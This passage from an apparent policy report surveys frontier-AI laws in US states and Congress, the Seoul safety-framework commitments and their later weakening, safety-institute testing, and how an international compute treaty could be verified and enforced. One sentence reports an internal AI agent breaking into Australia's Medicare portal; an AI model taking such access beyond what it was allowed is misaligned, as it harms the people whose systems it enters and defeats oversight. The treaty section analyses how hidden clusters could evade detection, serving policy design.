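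CSIS describes how New York's text changed. An earlier version covered models that had cost at least $100 million in computing to train, along with cheaper models trained on the outputs of larger ones. New York replaced both tests with California's compute and revenue thresholds. It also lowered its definition of a catastrophe from 100 deaths to California's 50, added loss of control to the list of risks, and removed a duty not to deploy models that were too dangerous.

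New York kept its own shorter deadline for reporting most incidents and did not copy California's protection for whistleblowers. A developer therefore still has to read both laws, but the hardest question, whether the law applies to that developer, now has the same answer in both states.

Massachusetts S. 2630, which was still a bill in June 2026, uses the same revenue test and reporting deadlines as California's SB 53. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", in which the other states moved quickly towards it once it was settled. This makes political sense because a legislator can tell companies that they already comply with the same rule in California, so the companies have less to complain about.

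Illinois's SB 315 borrows most of California's text, including its deadlines and 50-death definition, but also requires outside evaluation. Michigan's HB 4668 would do the same, though it was at an earlier stage.

The following table compares duties on developers of the most capable models. It leaves out Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Japan, whose laws are not built around such duties.

| Law | Safety framework | Testing | Incident reporting | Outside audit | Penalties |
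|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Yes, through the Code | Yes | Yes | Through the Code, with exceptions | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Yes, published | Risk assessment | Yes | Optional; must disclose whether used | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, published | Risk assessment | Yes | Optional; must disclose whether used | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
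| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, published | Risk assessment | Yes | Required | Yes, and evaluators can be penalised too |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Risk management system; results go to the ministry | Risk assessment | Must monitor and respond to incidents | No | Up to 30 million won |

The laws agree most on safety frameworks and risk assessment, which leading companies had largely adopted before any legislature required them. They differ most on outside audits and penalties, which cost companies more. The similarities are therefore weaker evidence of protection than the number of filled cells suggests. Korea's maximum fine, for example, equals about 20 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

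### Three proposals in Congress

The states have also influenced Congress. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to CSIS, the draft used the same core duties as the state laws and took a system of independent verification organisations from laws in Virginia and Connecticut. It would also have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, which would have stopped the states from trying anything stricter.

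By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals without that restriction. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would not override stronger state laws, and none has become law.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block a particular model that it found dangerous, but it sets no binding federal safety standards for developers to meet in general.
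- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

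These proposals share some duties with the state laws, but the power to block a model goes well beyond SB 53 and is closer to the ban on deploying dangerous models that New York removed from RAISE. Members of Congress are reviving an idea that state legislators dropped, so the spread of a modest law does not necessarily prevent a stricter one later. A stricter federal law may be hard to pass, though, because President Trump would normally have to sign it.

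If Congress enacted one of these bills but left stronger state laws in place, Illinois could keep its mandatory audits and other states could still copy Illinois. Developers would then have to deal with a federal regulator as well as the states.

### Telling copying from parallel invention

Arbitrary details that two laws share are much better evidence of copying than general requirements they share. Two legislatures that worry about the same technology will probably both ask developers to assess its risks, even if neither has read the other's law. But California's law uses 50 deaths to define a catastrophe and $500 million as its revenue test, and nothing about AI makes those figures more natural than 40 deaths or $400 million. New York replaced its own figures with both of California's, so coincidence is not a serious explanation.

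The same test gives a different result for California and the EU, whose laws have similar duties but differ on the compute threshold, the reporting deadlines and the harms they cover. CSIS argues that the two laws evolved together, without a Brussels Effect, because many of the same people and companies worked on both. Yoshua Bengio, for example, publicly supported California's vetoed SB 1047 and then led the group that drafted the risk-mitigation part of the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice-chair for the Code's transparency chapter and helped write the report that California's governor commissioned after the veto.

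The dates are consistent with influence in both directions between the US and the EU. Biden's executive order came in October 2023, before EU negotiators had settled their rules for general-purpose models, and the EU's Code came out in July 2025, before SB 53 became law. Legislators on both sides of the Atlantic also wrote down practices that developers had already adopted, so their laws could resemble each other even if no legislature copied another.

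Researchers could learn more by applying McNicholas and Crum's method to AI laws. They would have to include drafts, because comparing only the final texts would miss how RAISE became more like SB 53. They would also need to ask the drafters which texts they used, since two laws can share a word without one copying the other. South Korea's law uses "high-impact", like Canada's failed bill, rather than the EU's "high-risk", but that alone is poor evidence that the South Korean drafters had read the Canadian bill.

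So far, national AI laws have been copied only to a limited extent. Detailed duties on frontier developers have spread quickly between American states, which share a language, a legal tradition and the same few companies. Abroad, countries have mostly copied the EU's risk categories, and the only country in the group with frontier duties in force chose an American threshold and a very small fine. It is too early to say that the AI Act has failed to spread, because it has been in force for little more than two years, and it took five years for 40 countries to follow the GDPR. But those countries could hope for easier access to European data in return. A government that wants others to copy its frontier AI law may need to offer them something as useful, such as early access to its safety tests.

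## Did the summits change what companies and governments do?

Most summit promises are too vague to check. An exception is the promise sixteen AI companies made in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the Paris summit began on 10 February 2025.

### Who published a safety framework

About ten of the sixteen companies met the deadline in some form. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, ran a tracker of the Seoul commitments. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the tracker showed that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. Meta and xAI were among those that had not fully met them.

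Four more companies joined just before the deadline, and twelve of the twenty now have a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that have published nothing: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu (China), Mistral (France), Inflection AI (United States) and the Technology Innovation Institute (Abu Dhabi). IBM has summarised how it already governs AI, and Samsung has a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither among the twelve.

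There is little sign that companies that missed the deadline have published a framework since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine large developers, found in June 2026 that Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) had still not published one, sixteen months after the deadline. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it may have to give European officials a framework that the public never sees.

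*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that none of the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments has published a safety framework, though neither have five signatories from elsewhere. Chinese developers do seem willing to make promises, since seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments that closely resemble Seoul's (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). But DeepSeek has not published a framework either.

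### What reviewers found in the frameworks

A company could meet the deadline with a document that commits it to very little, so several groups have graded the contents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared all twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It used only the frameworks, so a company got no credit for good practices it hadn't included in its own. The Future of Life Institute also used research papers, test results and companies' answers to a survey.

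For comparison, fifteen companies made an earlier set of eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, on subjects such as testing, security and watermarks, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence that the companies had kept their commitments.

| Review | What it graded | Scoring | Result |
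|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | 16 original Seoul signatories | Letter grades | Best grade B−; six Fs |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 frameworks | 65 weighted criteria, each from 0 to 100% | Median 18%; from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic) |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 developers | Seven experts, using 37 indicators in six areas | For frameworks, from B− (Anthropic) to F; no overall grade above C+ |
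| Wang and colleagues | 16 White House signatories | 30 yes-or-no indicators | Average 53%; from 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI) |

The 53% and the 18% come from different scoring standards, so they don't show that companies kept their White House promises better. Wang and colleagues gave a full point wherever they found enough public evidence that a company had taken a given action. Stelling and colleagues chose a standard they knew was beyond current practice.

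A fairer measure of the frameworks is what other AI companies have already managed. If one company adopted the best existing provision on every criterion, it would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the best provisions together would score 75% and the median is 20%. Banks and airlines have had internal auditors and risk officers for a long time, so AI companies don't need a scientific breakthrough to appoint them. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. (Stelling and colleagues did the study at SaferAI, an organisation that helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. They disclose this.)

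The frameworks do better on procedure, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50% for setting out how the company decides whether to develop or release a model. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, because the frameworks rely on words like "severe" with no stated way to measure them. Measures against loss of control had a median score of 6%.

The missing thresholds weaken the most important promise companies made at Seoul, which was not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. Outsiders can't tell when a company has crossed a vague threshold. Governments also failed to finish the shared thresholds their ministers discussed in Seoul.

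The Future of Life Institute's grades also suggest that signing made little difference to companies that never published a framework. Four of the nine developers it graded have none. Z.ai and Mistral signed at Seoul and got a D− and an F for this area, the same grades as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign.

Of the White House commitments, companies did worst at showing that they protect model weights from theft. The average score was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies got zero. Some of the low scores are unfair, because companies have good reason to keep security measures secret and several of the sixteen largely don't develop models. But Wang and colleagues found that nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments. They recommend that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that make them, and allow the public to check the results.

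The Seoul summit improved on this by asking for a specific document by a set date, but it still left the checking to nonprofits and academics.

### Which companies weakened their promises

In February 2025 xAI published a draft framework with specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July it released Grok 4 without the model card (a public report on a model's tests and limits) that it had promised. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. In August xAI published the final framework without those thresholds. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and had changed "would" to "may" in several places.

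The third version of Google DeepMind's safety framework is also less specific than the second. One threshold in the second version covered AI that substantially accelerates AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 pace. The third version uses a vaguer baseline, "historical rates". It also replaces the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. However, it covers more dangers than before, including manipulation and the risks of using models inside the company.

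Anthropic made the most consequential change in February 2026, when version 3 of its policy removed the promise to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned their pause commitments. One of the institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

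The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons. Anthropic explained its decision at length, whereas Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic therefore followed the Seoul procedure best of the three, but its decision is harder to defend on substance, because the promise not to develop or deploy an intolerably risky model contains no exception for what competitors do.

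The model of free-riding would predict these changes. Anthropic and OpenAI now say they would support a pause if other leading developers, including those in China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify, a condition that a voluntary commitment can't meet.

### What would have happened anyway

According to METR, Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had theirs before the Seoul summit. These three frameworks, which reviewers rate among the best, therefore didn't result from the Seoul summit, although the commitments made there may have encouraged the companies to keep them.

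In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies with a framework and thirteen Seoul signatories that had promised one but not yet produced it. One of the four, Magic, was a small American developer that joined the commitments only later. That leaves eight companies whose frameworks might be a result of the Seoul commitments: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI.

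The timing suggests that the deadline mattered. About seven of the thirteen had published something by the time the Paris summit began, before any law required it. Meta and xAI are the most important cases because both build frontier models and neither had a framework before Seoul. Some of the eight might have published anyway, to keep up with competitors or reassure customers, and there is no good comparison group to settle this. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed nor published, but they also work under a different government.

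The EU's duties for the most capable models began to apply in August 2025, and California passed its law that September. The Seoul summit therefore probably led the largest developers to publish a framework six months to a year earlier than they otherwise would have. Five companies have published fuller versions since then, which the Future of Life Institute links to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe.

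That estimate may be too low, because the laws adopted an idea that companies had already put into practice. In 2025, a legislator could point to a dozen published frameworks and ask developers to follow them. The same law would have looked much more demanding if only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks.

### Safety institutes and access to models

Britain founded the first AI safety institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced its own the same week. Britain's institute grew out of its Frontier AI Taskforce, so the summit gave an existing project more money and attention. By November 2024 there were enough such bodies to form a network. International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) lists its ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United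 States. China is not a member. According to IAPS, it launched its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, at the Paris summit.

The summits also helped the institutes get access to models. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* lists an agreement by several companies to let Britain's institute test models before release as one of the results of Bletchley. In 2024 the American institute signed access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and late that year the two institutes tested new models from both companies before release. All this access was voluntary, and most other members have obtained much less.

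Testing before release can also come too late. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad use inside the company. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was internal, so a test timed for a public release could have missed it.

The network has run at least three joint tests. In the first, in late 2024, institutes in several countries tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and learned that small differences in method could change the results. The second tested two open-weight models in ten languages and found that the strength of their safeguards varied by language and type of harm. The third covered the risk that agents leak data, commit fraud or hack computers, and its organisers were more interested in how to run such tests than in the scores. Governments have therefore learned more about testing than about whether any particular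 frontier model is safe to release.

In 2025 governments began dropping the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February, and in June the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its founding statement had described a new phase of cooperation on AI safety. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a new focus on the science of testing, with Britain as coordinator.

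The network has continued its technical work, although its new name sounds like a retreat. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the same ten members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. A country that wants to accept another's tests needs this sort of guidance. The United States has stayed in the network while rejecting global governance of AI, and the network's narrower purpose probably makes that easier.

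The network doesn't decide how bad a result would have to be before a developer should stop. Ministers took up that question in Seoul, but the later summits dropped it.

### Why the agenda moved

No permanent body sets the summits' agenda, so each host can build the meeting around its own interests. Britain wanted to lead on safety, while France and India wanted investment and a larger place in the AI industry. Most of the countries that joined later have no frontier developer to regulate. After January 2025, the US government opposed much of what the first two summits had tried to start.

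Attendance also grew, from about 100 at Bletchley to more than 1,000 in Paris and a recorded 600,000 in New Delhi, according to *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026). An open event of that size can't serve the same purpose as a closed discussion among a few governments and developers.

People who worry mainly about catastrophic risk see this as dilution. IAPS calls the company commitments made in New Delhi a retreat from those made in Seoul, though it says the Seoul commitments had limited practical effect.

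Others think the early summits lacked legitimacy, because a small group of mostly rich countries was discussing a technology that affects everyone. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) credits the New Delhi summit with bringing the needs of poorer countries into the official programme, including access to computing and support for local innovation. A treaty that nearly every country has to join would need those countries' support. The larger summits have not simply served big companies, either. eTrade for all describes the Paris summit as very critical of AI monopolies.

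The people who were supposed to gain influence say they didn't, which is a problem for the second view. Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox", in which organisers increasingly invite civil society groups to speak but leave them out of decisions about the agenda. In New Delhi the groups could hold official sessions, and one of their events drew more than 400 people. But the organisers kept them out on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and technology executives. The summit's dates also clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan.

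Alanoca and Okolo think the summits have moved from governance and safety towards innovation and promoting national AI companies. If so, it was governments and companies wanting to do business that pushed catastrophic risk off the agenda, not poorer countries and campaigners, who lost ground along with the safety researchers. A summit could probably serve the researchers, poorer countries and campaigners better than New Delhi did.

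### Proposals to repair the series

Just before the Paris summit, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) recommended making the improvised series of meetings a more formal institution. It examined how the series chooses hosts, organises a secretariat, selects participants, sets its agenda and decides how often to meet. In July 2026, a partly different group reviewed what had happened since in a paper with the same title (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026).

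Hosting has improved most, because the series now has hosts up to 2028. On the other points it has hardly changed. It still depends on informal rules, an agenda chosen by the host and a temporary secretariat. The 2026 update therefore makes four recommendations again:

- Two tracks of participation, so that a large public event doesn't crowd out sustained work on frontier AI.
- A more durable secretariat.
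- Agendas that successive hosts coordinate.
- Technical meetings that complement the summits.

A permanent secretariat would probably help most. It could have put the unfinished Seoul thresholds on the agenda in Paris and asked each company for its framework when the deadline passed. This work now falls to volunteers. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include several large AI companies, promised in *Building Momentum* to track the commitments from all four summits before the one in Geneva. That would be useful, but a body that depends on those companies is not an ideal judge of whether they met their commitments.

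Technical meetings are the easiest to arrange, because the network of institutes already holds them, but there is no established way to bring their results to ministers. For example, if the institutes agreed on how to measure a dangerous ability, a coordinated agenda could require the next summit to discuss what level of it is intolerable.

The two-track plan is more controversial. Hickok and colleagues want "mingled tracks", in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together, because they think the present separation keeps outsiders away from decisions. A small track on frontier AI could easily make this worse. But a meeting of thousands is poorly suited to discussing the details of a biological weapons test, some of which should stay secret. Organisers could reduce the conflict by publishing the small track's agenda and conclusions, and by reserving seats in it for civil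 society and for countries without a frontier developer. These participants would need a say in the agenda, or they would have the same complaint as in New Delhi.

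## Could a treaty be verified and enforced?

Volunteers checked the summit commitments mostly by reading what companies had published. A treaty that limits training would need much stronger checks.

Inspectors would have to find out where the advanced chips are, what people are using them for, and whether forbidden research continues elsewhere. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that inspectors must do this without exposing model weights or code, since no government would let a rival copy them. They also point out that verification can show a developer stayed below a compute threshold, but not that the threshold keeps anyone safe.

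Koopmanschap and Barten divide compliance into three tasks: preventing anyone from acquiring chips outside the treaty's control, detecting computing capacity that is already outside that control, and preventing controlled facilities from breaking the rules. They compared eight proposals and found that most of the detail in them is about controlled facilities.

| Method | What it can show | How intrusive it is | Ready in 2026? |
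|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply records | Who bought new chips, and whether any went missing | Mostly affects chip companies and their customers | Partly; there is no shared international register |
| Remote location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Low | Feasible, but not yet compulsory |
| On-site inspection | How many chips a site has, and whether they are running | High | Yes |
| Satellite images | Data centres above about 10 megawatts (MW) | Low; needs no permission | Yes |
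| Electricity records | Large loads that run day and night | Moderate; exposes other customers' data | The data often exist, but need the utility's cooperation |
| Checks built into or beside chips | What the chips are computing | Low if automated and well designed | Mostly still in research |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret sites, forbidden research, false declarations | Low for whistleblowing, higher for interviews | Yes |

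### Following the chips

New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. Only three firms, for example, produce the high-bandwidth memory that frontier AI chips need. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Each country would have 120 days to register its existing clusters and would update the register at least every 90 days after that.

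Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But it has matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings, and an inspector needs to know which building the chips are in.

Smuggling makes the records less reliable. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite US export controls. The figure is very uncertain because it includes a guess at the amount of undetected smuggling.

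Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, whose team compared five ways to check a chip's location. Only physical inspections and "ping-based" checks were accurate, secure, verifiable and repeatable enough. A ping-based check measures how long a signal takes to travel from the chip to a trusted server and back. Signals cover about 200 km of optical fibre per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 km away. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. A ping can often show whether a chip has reached the wrong country, which is mainly what export officials need to know, but treaty inspectors would still have to visit the building where the chip is kept.

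The United States may soon require such checks on exported chips. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the annual defence bill tabled in December includes language from the Chip Security Act, though neither is yet law. The semiconductor industry's association had called the act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review report, quotes Congressman Bill Foster as saying that Nvidia's representatives privately replied, "yeah, of course we can do this".

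In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who is not a lawyer, points out a weakness in the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version would accept "periodic" audits, which could give an owner time to move chips before the auditors arrive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests a check that is harder to prepare for, in which officials ask an owner at short notice to return particular chips. The paper also recommends using export controls to test methods that a treaty would later need. This is sensible because the United States can start without China's agreement.

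### Inside a declared data centre

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates on-site inspection as usable now, but inspection requires many staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The MIRI draft would therefore give inspectors ongoing access to the chips, backed by tamper-proof cameras.

Running chips look much the same whether they are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Inspectors could measure the site's power use and internal network traffic, which differ between the two activities. They could also rerun a sample of the operator's declared work and compare the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves the site. If inspectors later had doubts, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched those fingerprints, and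 the inspectors would not need to trust the operator's chips.

Security features inside the chips could give the most detailed evidence by logging what each chip does. However, Baker and colleagues expect that people will be able to get around checks both inside and beside the chips until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that features able to withstand a competent state would take two to five years to develop.

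Until then, the MIRI draft offers a crude but reliable alternative. If inspectors cannot tell what a cluster is doing, its owner must switch it off, and inspectors check that it stays off. This is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect control of declared facilities to keep working well even as dangerous training needs fewer chips. Shutdowns could be very expensive, though, because the same chips may be serving hospitals or banks.

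Military sites are harder to verify. The MIRI draft lets sensitive facilities restrict foreign inspectors more and rely more on automated checks. But those checks don't work well enough yet, and a rival would most expect to find a secret project at a military site.

### Finding hidden data centres

Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A site that large usually needs cooling towers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10 MW figure comes from a single open-source study, whose software found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten cannot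 rule out that a state could hide even a site with 100,000 chips.

Electricity records could reveal much smaller sites. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling use about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Electricity companies have found loads of this size before. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared the power flowing through its lines with customers' meter readings and reduced electricity theft, much of it by cannabis growers, by more than 80%. Such searches can be intrusive. A digital rights group sued after Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers with unusually high use.

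Parshall's method works best when a small cluster has its own meter. If someone put the cluster inside a much larger business, inspectors would have to visit possible sites at random. The method also assumes that inspectors can trust the grid data, which is reasonable for a government policing its own territory but not for one checking a rival. States can also generate their own power. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, which is within the range of the largest naval reactors.

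### How many chips would a forbidden run need?

The number of chips depends on the size of the training run and how long the developer is willing to wait. The following example uses the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP and a run of 100 days. It assumes that:

- the developer uses H100s, which can each perform 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision, a format that trades accuracy for speed
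- the chips average 40% of that speed and never stop
- linking the chips together requires no extra computation
- the treaty counts every 8-bit operation as one FLOP.

One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the number of chips is:

10^24 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 146

These chips would have cost about $4.6 million in 2025 and would fit in two shipping containers. The estimated 450,000 smuggled chips are about 3,000 times as many.

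A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be well behind today's best. Training one that now takes 10^26 FLOP would require 100 times as many chips, or about 14,600. That is above the satellite limit, but better algorithms would reduce the number needed each year.

The table compares two cases. In the first, algorithms keep improving at the rate the MIRI draft assumes, so the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. In the second, research restrictions slow this to a factor of 1.5, a figure Parshall uses for a treaty of this kind, and the developer trains for 740 days. Parshall calculates that at today's pace a run longer than about four and a half months isn't worth starting, because a later run with better chips and methods would overtake it. Under the treaty, slower progress raises that limit to about two years.

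| Years after the treaty starts | H100s needed: fast progress, 100-day run | H100s needed: slow progress, 740-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14,600 | 1,980 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 880 |
| 4 | 180 | 390 |
| 6 | 20 | 170 |

With fast progress, the 100-day run drops below the satellite limit after about four months and below 16 chips after a little over six years. Restricting research delays the drop below 16 chips to nearly 12 years. But the patient developer starts below the satellite limit, so the treaty cannot rely on satellites even on its first day.

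The real numbers would fall less smoothly than this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Newer chips also lower every figure in the table, because eight Nvidia B200s do the work of about 18 H100s.

### Where the MIRI draft first fails

The MIRI draft treaty is strongest on preventing uncontrolled acquisition of advanced chips. Its parties could monitor the few companies that make them and, in the worst case, halt production. China's growing chip industry makes this harder, but China would be a founding member. Controlling declared facilities could also work, though the parties might have to switch many of them off at first.

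The draft fails first at detecting hidden computing capacity, because it limits undeclared clusters to 16 H100s and satellites can only find much larger ones. Scher and colleagues think agencies can find sites with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

Random inspections would not close this gap at the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites are large enough to conceal a 16-chip cluster. If a developer spread a run of 10^26 FLOP over many such clusters, fewer than 3,000 inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one within two years. A run of 10^25 FLOP would require about 24,000 inspections a year, because there would be fewer clusters to find. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only two clusters, and by the same method inspectors would have to make about 91,000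 visits a year, compared with the roughly 30,000 that the US workplace safety agency makes.

Failing to detect a 16-chip cluster would not be a disaster in the treaty's early years. On the assumptions above, the cluster would need about two and a half years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and the resulting model would probably be weaker than many that people could already download. Medium-sized sites are much more worrying, because just under 10,000 H100s could perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 740 days, five times California's threshold for a frontier model. Early efforts under the treaty should focus on finding sites with roughly 1,000 to 10,000 chips. These sites need a lot of equipment and staff, so supply records and informants have a reasonable chance of exposing them.

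### Verifying limits on research

If the MIRI draft's ban on research failed, the number of chips inspectors must find would, by this calculation, fall quickly. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with such a ban: eight for covert projects, 12 for organisations that have declared themselves, five for monitored chips, and three to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading.

Known AI companies are the easiest to watch. Inspectors could work there full time, as they have at American nuclear power plants since 1978. An AI system could read the companies' code and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would need to know that it had been given all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Companies could also register research plans in advance, which would mainly prevent accidental breaches.

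Covert projects are much harder to find, because many useful experiments need only a few chips. Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising methods. The US financial regulator pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families. Interviews are also ready to use, and treaty inspectors already conduct them at chemical plants. Scher suggests that a researcher's home government might oversee the interview to prevent abuse, but this could silence the researcher if that government were running the secret project.

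Inspectors might also catch forbidden research when it moves to large data centres. Practitioners report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail at scale, so a secret team would eventually want a lot of computing power. If it used a monitored data centre, inspectors could review the training code and ask where an unfamiliar method came from. A team with a large enough data centre of its own would avoid this check.

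Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, mainly because most researchers and investors obey the law. That may hold while people do the research, but AI systems are taking over more of it. Once they can do it themselves, a secret project will need chips but hardly any scientists, leaving fewer people to interview or recruit as informants. Verifying the research ban would then depend almost entirely on finding hidden data centres, which is already the first part of the treaty to fail. Scher also warns that governments could use some of the verification methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

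### Responding to a violation

Detection deters a government only if the penalty for being caught is large enough. In a simple model that Parshall uses, a state will cheat if the chance of getting caught is less than gain ÷ (gain + penalty). Suppose that secretly building a powerful AI is worth 20, as in the earlier example of a race. If the penalty is also 20, inspectors need a better than 50% chance of catching the project. If the penalty is only 5, they need a better than 80% chance. The penalty must also come before the project succeeds, because a state with a decisive lead in AI might ignore sanctions.

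The MIRI draft sets a suitably fast timetable. A government accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council then orders a challenge inspection, the government must admit inspectors within 24 hours. The council can respond to a proven violation by requiring more monitoring, making the government give up chips, or calling for sanctions. Outside emergencies, members would try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before sabotage or force.

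These steps let governments match the response to the offence. Filing a register late might lead to extra inspections, while the owner of an undeclared cluster would lose the chips. The draft doesn't specify a response for each violation. It should, because governments will probably lose time if they have to negotiate each penalty during a crisis.

A chip embargo is the trade measure best suited to AI. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could cut off most of the supply of advanced chips, memory and chipmaking machines, even if other countries did not take part. But an embargo would not affect chips the violator already has, which last for several years. It would come too late to stop a 100-day training run, though it would make the next one harder. It would also work less well against China, which makes some of its own AI chips. Countries could act faster by cutting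 off the violator's access to data centres abroad.

The larger problem is how to enforce the treaty if the United States or China violates it. The MIRI draft gives each a veto on its council, which, read literally, would let the violator block an inspection of its own territory and then a finding against itself. Either country could also veto enforcement by the UN Security Council. The other members could still impose sanctions on their own, but few countries could afford a long trade conflict with either power.

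Any member may also use sabotage or force on its own if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The council reviews such actions only afterwards. Members could respond to a violation by a small state with increasingly serious measures, but the collective measures could all be blocked if the violator were one of the two states most able to break the treaty. Other governments would then have to act alone or do nothing.

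One remedy would be to deny the accused state a vote on inspections and on the milder penalties. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although no member has ever requested one. The two powers might be less willing to sign a treaty with this rule, but if either could veto inspections, the other would have good reason to doubt its compliance.

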